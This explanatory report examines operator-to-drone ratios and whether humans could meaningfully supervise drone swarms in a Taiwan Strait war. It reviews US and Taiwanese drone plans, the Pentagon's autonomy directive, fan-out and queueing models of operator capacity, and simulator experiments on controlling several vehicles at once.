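# Operator-to-drone ratios and human supervision of drone swarms in a Taiwan Strait war

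## What is planned for the Taiwan Strait and what an operator-to-drone ratio measures

An operator-to-drone ratio shows how many drones one person directs at the same time. "Drone" here means any uncrewed vehicle, whether an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground robot. A pilot with a single aircraft works at 1:1. Someone directing a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves and take orders as a group, may work at 1:20 or 1:100. The ratio matters for the Taiwan Strait, the water between China and Taiwan, because the United States, Taiwan and China all plan to use large numbers of drones there and want one person to direct many of them. It is far from obvious that one person could still supervise that many drones during heavy fighting.

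Taiwan governs itself, but China's ruling Communist Party considers it part of China and refuses to rule out taking it by force. American law requires Washington to provide the island with the means to defend itself. But US policy has long left open whether American forces would join the fight, as Reuters' *Inspired by Ukraine war, Taiwan launches drone blitz to counter China* explains.

### The American "hellscape"

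Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, which would run an American war over Taiwan, made the best-known plan public on 10 June 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that he spoke of turning the Strait into an uncrewed hell, in which swarms of drones would oppose any Chinese attempt to occupy the island. He said the plan was real and achievable but gave no details. Chinese forces would start from the far shore of the Strait and most American forces from across an ocean. The plan's likely appeal is that drones already in place could slow a landing while American ships and aircraft make the journey.

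Since then the US government has published much about offices and purchases but very little about the plan itself. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 29 June, puts one official in charge of nearly all American work on drones and defences against them. (The Pentagon now uses "Department of War" as a second name.) The portfolio covers the smaller classes of uncrewed aircraft, surface and underwater vessels, ground robots and swarming software. It excludes the largest acquisition programmes and the Navy's current medium-sized uncrewed ship. Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field its own at scale.

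The new office will influence the operator-to-drone ratio but will not set it. It oversees the swarming software, sets safety certification standards, judges when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding. Its authority to direct other organisations does not cover the operational use of forces, so commanders will decide how many vehicles one sailor or soldier directs in a given operation. The memorandum contains no figure for vehicles per operator.

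On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts, and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability and 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander. The memo also set 4 December 2026 as the date for telling the services what career fields they need for robotics. The Pentagon is therefore still organising the career field that swarm operators would come from.

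Sources disagree on whether the command must be authorised by statute. Vincent writes that it must. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which says the command "remains a concept", holds that the president could create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the commander would need Senate confirmation and that the budget powers Hegseth described may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has written a similar command, with narrower acquisition powers, into its version of the annual defence bill.

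Hardware deliveries have outpaced the law, but so far they have gone to another theatre. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that in 2026 the new office supplied US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. Deliveries to Indo-Pacific Command are among the next steps. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that in October the leaders of Project Agincourt promised that each theatre would build its own mix of systems and that nobody would declare them ready on paper. The hellscape in the Strait is therefore an announced intention with a growing organisation behind it, and the planned hellscape's size is not public.

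### Taiwan's purchases and China's aims

In 2023, Reuters reported that Taiwan had hundreds of military drones of four types, while China had an estimated tens of thousands of more than 50 types. At the time, Taiwan's government aimed to build more than 3,200 military drones by mid-2024.

The Cabinet and the opposition-controlled legislature have argued over much larger sums recently. The Cabinet first asked for an eight-year special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, but the legislature capped it at NT$780 billion (Chuang, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*, 2026). On 18 June the Cabinet proposed a separate NT$210 billion (US$6.6 billion) over six years for domestically produced drones, to replace the drone money lost in that cut (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones*, 2026). On 27 August the legislature instead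 passed the opposition's version, which caps spending at NT$240 billion in principle but allows more with the legislature's approval (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap (update)*, 2026).

The higher ceiling does not guarantee more money. The law that passed only authorises spending, at up to NT$40 billion a year, and the government must still win each year's share in the ordinary budget. A special budget would have released money at once. *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog Strategy* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) notes that no money can be released until the 2027 budget passes, and that the 2026 budget did not pass until 14 August 2026. The title of Chuang (2026), *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo*, fairly describes the situation at the end of August.

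Under the Cabinet's proposal, Taiwan would have bought roughly 210,000 drones and uncrewed vessels by 2031, at an average of about NT$1 million (some US$31,000) each. The law that replaced the proposal may not cover the same number, but it names the kinds of vehicle the armed forces had requested: coastal surveillance drones, coastal attack drones and one-way attack boats. These are cheap machines meant for use in large numbers near the shore, and a force with 200,000 of them cannot assign a pilot to each one.

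The public evidence on China is thinner. Portfolio describes a study by a team from the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, led by the engineer Chen Huijie. The team simulated a drone-only blockade of an island with terrain like Taiwan's. Large and medium-sized drones carried out reconnaissance and attacks, while smaller ones carried out reconnaissance and patrols against radars. Above a certain number of drones, the simulated force could control the island and the surrounding waters. The advantages the team listed included low cost, small losses and quick reactions, and it expected uncrewed groups to speed up the whole cycle from reconnaissance through decision to attack. The study is good evidence of what Chinese military engineers consider worth investigating, but weak evidence about human operators, because simulated drones can run without anyone understanding what they are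 doing.

### Why planners want high ratios

Trained people are the scarcest resource in all these plans. Suppose that Taiwan owned 210,000 vehicles and had one in twenty in use at a time. At a ratio of 1:1, the 10,500 active vehicles would need 10,500 operators at a time, and perhaps three times as many to cover all shifts around the clock. At 1:20, the number needed at a time falls to 525, and at 1:100 to 105. A country can replace a lost US$31,000 drone much faster than it can train an operator, so each increase in the number of vehicles per operator appears to ease the shortage of trained people.

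The need for radio contact is another reason to let drones act more independently. Someone steering a vehicle by hand needs continuous video and control signals, and a few seconds of jamming can lose the vehicle. An order to search a stretch of coast takes one short message, after which the vehicles can carry on by themselves. Designers who want drones to survive a broken link therefore build in the same independence that lets one person direct many. Planning studies address the separate question of how much communication would survive in the Strait.

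An invasion fleet would also bring many ships and landing craft within reach over a short period. A defender would want its attack vehicles to arrive together, so that the ships' guns and missiles could not deal with them one at a time. Fifty pilots talking over a radio would struggle to time such an attack, but software can do it routinely. American doctrine has also moved toward autonomy. The Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 and wrote that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

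These are reasons to want a high ratio. They have no bearing on whether a person can manage one.

### What the figure counts

"One operator, one hundred drones" can describe very different arrangements. A hypothetical unit might have 100 drones, one swarm commander who gives the swarm its orders, six people who launch, recover and recharge the aircraft, and three safety pilots who can take over a drone that behaves unexpectedly. At a given moment, 40 drones are in the air, with 12 carrying out an order and 28 circling until needed.

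| What goes into the count | Vehicles | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone assigned to the unit | 100 | 1 | 1:100 |
| Drones in the air | 40 | 1 | 1:40 |
| Drones carrying out an order | 12 | 1 | 1:12 |
| Drones in the air, with the whole crew | 40 | 10 | 1:4 |

All four ratios are true of the same unit at the same moment. The 1:40 ratio is closest to the definition, because the 28 circling drones still take orders from the commander and the 60 on the ground do not. But 1:40 alone would mislead readers about the commander's workload, for which the twelve active drones are a better guide, and about the number of people the unit must recruit, feed and protect, which is ten. The launch, repair and safety crews should therefore be counted separately and reported with the ratio.

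The ratio can also mislead because it leaves out how long the operator controls the drones and under what conditions. A commander may control 40 drones for a three-minute demonstration or for an eight-hour watch in which drones break down and the enemy shoots at them, and the ratio is 1:40 in both cases. The same caution applies to Chinese swarm tests and to the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a project for software that lets one person direct many vehicles.

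The figure is also silent about what the person does, and here three jobs go by the name of "controlling" drones.

Piloting means steering one vehicle. The operator watches its camera, sets its course and speed, and can do little else. A large military drone often takes two people, a pilot and someone to run the sensors, so the operator-to-drone ratio can be 2:1.

Tasking individual vehicles means telling each one where to go or what to look at and leaving the steering to its autopilot. An operator searching a harbour this way sends one drone to the breakwater, another to the fuel tanks and a third to the ferry berth, then returns to each as it finishes or runs into trouble. The work grows with the number of vehicles because each will eventually need a new instruction.

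Ordering a group by tactics means choosing from a set of predefined group behaviours. For example, the commander marks a harbour on a map and orders a survey, and the software decides how many drones to send, which pier each one covers and what to do if one drops out. Adding drones need not add orders, because the commander's work now grows with the number of groups and unexpected events. However, the commander no longer chooses what each drone does next, and may not know.

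Tasking individual vehicles and ordering tactics are both forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, watches them and steps in when necessary. Piloting one drone and ordering tactics for 100 are different jobs, so the ratios 1:1 and 1:100 don't show that the second operator is a hundred times as capable. An operator's job can also change during a mission. A commander who takes over the steering of one damaged boat to bring it home is piloting for those minutes and leaves the rest of the swarm unwatched.

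Supervision of armed drones also differs in whether an attack needs the operator's approval. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an attack and waits for approval, so the target may escape while the operator is busy. Under management by exception, the machine attacks unless the operator forbids it in time, so an attack goes ahead unreviewed if the operator is too busy to look at it. Assigning more drones to each operator creates pressure towards management by exception. If 60 drones each propose an attack once every ten minutes, the operator receives six proposals a minute and has ten seconds for each, with no time for anything else.

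The revised American targeting doctrine contains a similar distinction between current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and future ones, "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to passages quoted by Bloomberg. Monitoring is a looser term than management by exception because it doesn't specify whether the person watching can veto an action, or for how long. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

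### When supervision is meaningful

An operator-to-drone ratio can be high even when the operator is only watching. This report therefore counts a person as supervising only if they see what is about to happen, understand it well enough to judge, have time to decide, and can stop it. This is a working test with no legal standing. A hypothetical case from the Strait shows how each condition can fail while the other three hold.

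A swarm commander's map shows thirty attack boats as a single symbol heading north. When two of the boats turn towards a fishing vessel, the symbol does not change, so the commander misses a mistake they would have recognised and had a minute to correct.

A failure of understanding is harder to notice. Suppose the screen labels a civilian ferry a "troop transport" with 87 per cent confidence. Ferries can also carry soldiers, so the label might have been right, but the screen does not show the evidence for it. The commander can see the proposed attack, has time to consider it and has a working abort button, but has no basis for judging whether the attack should go ahead.

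A commander can run out of time to check targets when several drones propose them at once. Under management by exception, an attack goes ahead unless the commander stops it. If twelve drones each propose a target at the same moment, the commander has twenty seconds to respond, and a careful check takes ten seconds, then the commander can check only two targets and the other ten attacks go ahead unexamined. The commander would have had ample time to check any one of the twelve if it had arrived alone.

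Finally, the commander spots an error with half a minute to spare and orders the drone to break off. Jamming has cut the link, so the order never arrives. Because the drone is able to fly without a link, it continues to the wrong target.

All four conditions must hold for the same decision. Because they apply to decisions rather than fleets, no single ratio can mark the limit. One person might supervise a hundred drones photographing a coastline but lose control of five that are attacking. The test is also a matter of degree. "Well enough to judge" has no unit, so researchers can only estimate it from things they can count, such as errors missed and seconds taken.

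Official American policy uses a different standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, on 25 January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that both commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It sets no minimum level and does not require a person to approve each attack. Because it covers commanders as well as operators, someone could exercise that judgement hours before an attack, by choosing the area, time and kind of target before the vehicles leave. The four conditions are stricter on this point, since they concern the person watching when the attack is about to happen. In the case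 of the twelve drones, a lawyer could argue that a commander who had approved the mission beforehand had exercised appropriate judgement, even though the working test would still count ten failures.

The directive as a whole comes closer to the test than its best-known phrase does. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in the AI policy database AGORA, lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, which resembles the test's condition that the person can stop it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) reads the directive as requiring procedures to ensure that weapons function as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow for termination. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with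 the law of war. None of these requirements sets a limit on how many vehicles one person may direct.

The directive's wording may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a limited revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. By then, Gallego had asked Hegseth what would protect American troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. No 2026 version has come to light, so the 2023 wording is the latest known,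 and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

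## Mathematical models of how many vehicles one person can handle

American policy sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may direct, but researchers have tried to calculate one since the early 2000s. Their models treat the operator's attention as a limited amount of time that the vehicles use up. The models can show when an operator would run out of time to decide. Having enough time is one of the four conditions for meaningful supervision, and the models are less useful for assessing the other three.

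### Fan-out

The best-known estimate is fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle before performance falls. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah developed it for robots that do jobs such as search and rescue. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a vehicle each time it needs attention. Neglect time is how long the operator can then leave it alone before its performance becomes unacceptable.

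In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of attention and then runs for 300 seconds without any. It takes up 20 seconds in every 320, or one-sixteenth of the operator's time, so sixteen such drones would take up all of it. In general:

share of attention per vehicle = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

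fan-out = 1 ÷ share of attention per vehicle = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) illustrate the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. After the operator has dealt with one drone, 300 seconds pass before it needs help again. In that time, the operator can make 20-second visits to fifteen other drones, for a total of sixteen.

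A slightly different version appears in work from 2004 by Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*. They divided activity time by interaction time, where activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. A robot may also be making progress while the operator is attending to it, and they called the share of interaction time for which this is true the overlap:

activity time = neglect time + overlap × interaction time

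fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + overlap

If the vehicle keeps working throughout the interaction, the overlap is one and the two versions agree. A factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up has an overlap of zero, so the example gives 15 machines instead of 16. The difference is trivial at high ratios. A car moves while the driver steers but has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one.

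Olsen and Wood preferred activity time because their first attempts to measure neglect time had failed. They had placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long each ran before getting stuck. The results consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Videotapes showed users redirecting robots that were heading for dead ends, and giving them short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's trust as well as the robot's engineering. A commander who expects jamming and decoys will probably check a drone more often than its manufacturer would think necessary.

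To test the equation, Olsen and Wood held contests in which eight people at a time, each with 18 simulated robots, raced to find targets in mazes. With robots that planned their own way around nearby obstacles, average fan-out was 5.1 at an obstacle density of 35 per cent and 9.1 at 22 per cent. In another contest, with less capable robots, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 as the robots' speed rose fivefold, because faster robots ran into trouble sooner. Fan-out therefore depends on the setting as well as the vehicle, and a figure from a clear test range would not hold among wrecks, decoys and enemy fire. The contests also left out losses from collisions, since the simulated robots never crashed.

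Nobody can time an operator's thinking directly, so the researchers used the contests to test the equation indirectly. If the equation was right, activity time divided by fan-out should have been the same for every type of robot with the same controls. In the first two contests, the ratio was the same within the limits of chance. When the researchers shrank the display so that users had to scroll, the ratio differed between robot types, and the simplest robots took noticeably more effort than the others. Olsen and Wood concluded that the equation captured many of the effects of handling several robots but missed some, particularly when fan-out was close to one.

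They also suspected that interaction time grows with the number of vehicles. An operator has to work out which vehicle needs help, recall what it was doing, decide what to do and give the command, and the first two steps take longer with a larger fleet. An interaction time measured with one drone would then underestimate the time needed with sixteen. If it rose from 20 seconds to 30, the example's fan-out would drop from 16 to 11.

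The formula also applies only to identical vehicles that operate independently, whereas Taiwan plans to buy a mixture of aircraft and boats. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues proposed checking that each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. For example, a team might have ten surveillance drones that can run unattended for ten minutes and one attack boat that can run unattended for one minute, with each vehicle needing 20 seconds of attention. The ten drones need 200 seconds in total, which exceeds the boat's one minute, so the team counts as unmanageable. The check is stricter than necessary, because the operator could return to the boat after every two or three drones. But the operator could then never spend more than a minute at a time on anything else, and the total number of vehicles does not show this limit.

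*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes fan-out as the way researchers estimate the largest number of drones one person can control, although the six pilots in the paper's trial kept track of only five to ten.

### Waiting time

A fan-out of 16 is possible only if each drone asks for help at the moment the operator finishes with the last one. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the underlying model assumes this kind of orderly switching and ignores false alarms. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had by then tackled the problem of delays. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting, either because the operator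 is busy with another vehicle or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 20 seconds of waiting to each interaction lowers the result for the drone in the earlier example to 300 ÷ 40 + 1, or 8.5. One person can then handle eight drones instead of sixteen, even though the drones work as well as before.

The formula treats both delays alike, but they waste different amounts of time. When a drone waits in line, the operator is working on another one, so only the waiting drone loses time. But the operator may be doing nothing useful while a drone waits unnoticed, and then the operator's time is lost too. Halving the fleet is therefore about right when the operator has failed to notice problems, and cautious when drones are waiting in line. Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula to set an upper limit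 and did not claim that it would predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

In their experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions. Aircraft waiting in line waited an average of 35 seconds, while those with a problem the operator had not noticed waited an average of 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Most of the lost capacity therefore came from operators not noticing problems, which longer working hours would not fix.

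When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The 36 per cent fall occurred under management by exception, in which the operator had 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing. Another version of the software flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked other problems, and requests piled up.

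These percentages come from only three people per version of the software, and the paper warns against generalising from so few. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the times it measured do not apply to real aircraft. The finding that unnoticed problems matter is more credible, because the delays they caused outweighed the other delays in both sessions.

### The operator as a queue

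Fan-out is a single number and doesn't show what happens as the number of vehicles approaches it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can model this. Requests from the drones wait in line for the operator, and each takes some of the operator's time. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation of this kind, in which one person uses a mix of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines to protect an asset against several enemies at once.

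The basic measure is utilisation, the share of the operator's time taken up by tasks that demand action:

utilisation = vehicles × seconds per decision ÷ seconds between decisions for each vehicle

Suppose 100 drones each ask one operator to approve a strike once every 20 minutes, and each approval takes 15 seconds. These figures are illustrative. Five requests arrive every minute and the operator can answer four, so utilisation is 100 × 15 ÷ 1,200, or 125 per cent. If the drones keep sending new requests while they wait, 60 requests are outstanding after an hour and the latest will wait 15 minutes. If each drone instead circles until it gets an answer, the queue levels off at about 20 drones, which leaves a fifth of the swarm out of action at any moment.

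At 100 per cent utilisation the operator could serve 80 drones, since 80 approvals of 15 seconds fill 20 minutes. This is the original fan-out calculation in another form, and it assumes that the operator never pauses and that no two drones need help at the same time.

Real requests do not arrive so neatly. In the simplest queue, they come at random and independently of one another, decision times vary widely around their average, and the operator takes requests in order of arrival. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is then:

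average wait = seconds per decision × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Drones | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 56 | 70% | 35 seconds |
| 64 | 80% | 60 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 135 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 285 seconds |

Increasing the swarm from 56 drones to 72 makes it less than a third larger but almost quadruples the wait. In 135 seconds a boat travelling at 30 knots covers about two kilometres, so the picture the drone based its request on may be badly out of date. If every decision took exactly 15 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would still almost quadruple.

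Some requests would also wait much longer than the average. At 70 per cent utilisation, the operator would not yet have started on about 38 per cent of requests after 30 seconds, the length of the veto period in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Under management by exception, many attacks would therefore go ahead before the operator had looked at them. The share would be somewhat lower than 38 per cent, because each attack that goes ahead unreviewed leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the rest.

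Simple queueing models assume that an operator is equally alert however many vehicles are waiting. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) tested this assumption in a simulation with 74 participants and a mixed fleet. Vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busy for more of the time, and a computer model that included this relationship predicted the results better. Because more drones make the operator busier, and therefore slower to turn to the drone that needs help, the waits in the table are probably too short at the upper end.

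### The 70 per cent ceiling

A common rule of thumb is that operators should be busy no more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the example, this would allow 56 drones. Cummings and Mitchell write that performance declines significantly beyond 70 per cent and cite three works: a queueing analysis of air traffic controllers by Schmidt (1978), a textbook by Rouse (1983), and an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007).

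Schmidt found that delays grew rapidly as controllers' busy time rose from 65 to 75 per cent. But delays do this in any queue, including one served by a machine, so his result is weak evidence that human judgement in particular deteriorates at 70 per cent. An experiment by Cummings and Guerlain bears more directly on human performance. In it, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight, and those with 16 missiles did markedly worse than those with 8 or 12. Cummings and Guerlain took this as support for the 70 per cent threshold and suggested that it might apply more widely. But the experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so it shows only roughly where the decline begins.

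Busy time is also a crude measure. As Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge, utilisation does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. Ten minutes spent moving points on a map count the same as ten minutes deciding whether a ship is a legitimate target. Software can record clicks, but clicks don't show whether an operator staring at the screen is thinking hard or has lost track.

The 70 per cent ceiling is best used as a planning allowance, and it has to cover everything the operator does. The figure of 56 drones assumes that all of this time goes to approvals. If watching the map and talking to headquarters took 20 per cent of the operator's time, 50 per cent would remain for approvals, enough for 40 drones. The number of drones is even more sensitive to the time allowed for each decision. If each approval took a minute instead of 15 seconds, the operator could handle 14 drones with no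 other tasks.

### When requests arrive together

Requests for approval would probably come in bursts during a battle, because drones that travel together find the same ships at about the same time and planners want them to attack together. If an invasion convoy came within range and 40 drones requested approval within two minutes, an operator would have three seconds per request to answer them all in that time.

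At 15 seconds per decision, the operator would get through eight requests in the two minutes, and clearing all 40 would take ten minutes. Yet if no other requests arrived that hour, average utilisation would be 17 per cent, far below the ceiling, so a staffing plan based on hourly averages would show that the operator had time to spare.

Software could put the most urgent requests first, but the others would then wait longer. A second operator would help only if the work could be divided in time, and answering all 40 requests in two minutes, at 15 seconds each, would take five people. The remaining option is to reduce the number of decisions.

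### Group tactics and individual strikes

A swarm commander who orders tactics for whole groups has fewer decisions to make than one who directs each drone. If a swarm is split into five groups and each needs a 30-second order every ten minutes, the commander's utilisation is 5 × 30 ÷ 600, or 25 per cent, whether each group contains ten drones or a hundred. Fan-out assumes independent vehicles, so it does not describe this arrangement. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested group tactics with real vehicles in its OFFSET trials.

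Researchers call control "scale invariant" when it takes the same effort whatever the size of the swarm. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common aim, pursued by hiding the details of individual vehicles. It adds that operators often still need access to single vehicles, for example to diagnose faults, and that no one swarm size can serve as a general limit. Workload stays independent of swarm size only as long as the software deals with most problems itself. If each drone had a fault that took 20 seconds of the commander's time every two hours, 100 drones would add 28 percentage points to the commander's utilisation and 500 would add 139.

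Requiring a person to approve every strike makes workload depend on the number of drones again. A commander can send out a hundred drones with one order, but more armed drones will find more targets, and each target needs a decision. With the five groups, the faults and the strike approvals from the earlier example, the commander of 100 drones would have a utilisation of 178 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without the approvals. Under the 70 per cent ceiling, the commander could handle approvals from only about 13 of the 100 drones.

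The commander could instead approve an attack by a whole group of drones at once. This still counts as a check if one judgement can reasonably cover every target, as it may for ten landing craft sailing in formation with a naval escort. But if the ten targets are scattered among ferries and fishing boats, each needs its own assessment, and a 15-second approval of the whole group allows only 1.5 seconds per target.

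### Errors, fatigue and the quality of decisions

None of these formulas has a term for a wrong decision. In the models, an interaction ends when the operator issues a command, and a bad command takes no longer than a good one. Some mistakes would create extra work later, such as sending a boat into shallow water, where someone has to steer it out. But an attack on a civilian ferry would add nothing to the operator's workload, so it would not affect the calculation.

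The formula also leaves out fatigue. Decision times stay fixed, so the example gives 56 drones in both the first ten minutes and the eighth hour of a watch. Some evidence suggests that what an operator has just been doing also matters. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked which colour it had been and how demanding the task was. People tended to report a higher workload after a small cut in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same. A formula that includes only the current number of drones cannot reproduce this effect. The effect was modest, however, as it disappeared with larger changes, and small changes had little influence on accuracy. Watching short clips is also very different from commanding a swarm.

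The models' most serious omission is the quality of the decision. Capacity depends on seconds per decision, so the easiest way to raise it is to decide faster. If the operator in the example spent three seconds on each approval instead of 15, the 70 per cent ceiling would allow 280 drones instead of 56. The result would be the same whether better software had made the evidence quicker to read or the operator had stopped reading it.

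## Laboratory experiments on controlling several vehicles at once

Researchers can use experiments, but not mathematical models, to tell careful decisions from careless ones, because they know what every vehicle in a simulated mission was doing and can compare it with what the operator noticed. Volunteers usually supervise a few vehicles on a screen, then more, while researchers record the mission's results, the volunteers' errors and their workload, which is the demand that tasks place on a person's capacity. Some experiments also measure situation awareness, which is whether the person knows what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next. This is close to two of the conditions for meaningful supervision, seeing what is about to happen and understanding it well enough to judge.

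In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini describe an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the available information. A swarm commander who cut each approval from 15 seconds to three would probably also decide less accurately.

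### Early limits, from one aircraft to twelve missiles

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the largest number of vehicles one person handled in earlier simulator studies. They split the work into three jobs: keeping each vehicle stable, navigating it, and managing the mission, which includes choosing targets. Software kept the vehicles stable in every study. The table gives the review's estimates of who did the other two jobs. "Manual" means the person decided, "automatic" means the software decided alone, and "consent" and "exception" mean management by consent and management by exception.

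| Study | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, audible alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Cummings and colleagues, attacks on air defences | Consent | Shortlist of options, or consent | 5 |
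| Lewis and colleagues | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Hilburn and colleagues, air traffic control | Exception | None | 11 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

The lowest figures come from Dixon and colleagues, who studied small aircraft like the US Army's Shadow, which normally takes a crew of two. They thought one person could fully control two aircraft if the automation was reliable. But performance still fell when workload rose, even with perfectly reliable automation.

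Ruff and colleagues gave operators up to four aircraft and compared two ways of sharing decisions with the software. Management by consent produced the best performance, the highest ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, also with four aircraft, favoured management by exception. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Cummings and Mitchell calculated capacity from the time vehicles spent waiting. Management by exception lets the software go ahead without the operator, so it is bound to do well on that measure, whether or not the software's decisions are good.

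Dunlap tested four, six and eight combat aircraft and limited the final design to four. In one experiment, operators had grown used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually right, and destroyed more non-targets.

The munitions that Lewis and colleagues simulated most resemble the attack drones planned for the Strait. The operator set goals, and the munitions found targets and coordinated which of them would attack. Lewis and colleagues estimated that one person could control eight, assuming the munitions could do this without help, but no weapon in service could do so when the review appeared.

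Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment produced the highest figure. Performance had already fallen at 16 missiles, which Chen and colleagues describe as the limit before the decline, so 12 is the safer reading. Under time pressure and interrupted by messages, participants often picked an adequate missile instead of the best one available.

### Why the limits differ

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues noticed that the number of vehicles one operator could control levelled off at four or five under management by consent. They linked the higher figures, between eight and twelve, to management by exception. But their own estimates suggest that navigation accounted for most of the increase. Operators in the missile experiment still approved changes of target, as Ruff's operators did, but they no longer had to think about routes.

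The evidence for this pattern is loose and comes from nine rows of a table. The studies were designed for other purposes, and the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards. In most of the studies, "controlled effectively" meant that expert observers found the performance acceptable. The missiles were also fast, one-way vehicles, so the operator had little to do beyond choosing where each should go.

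Experiments with simulated search robots support the same conclusion more directly. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) found that navigation limited how many robots a person could control. They recommended automating navigation and leaving people to search for and identify targets. In a Taiwan Strait war, this would give operators more time to judge targets, but the extra vehicles they could control would also find more targets to judge.

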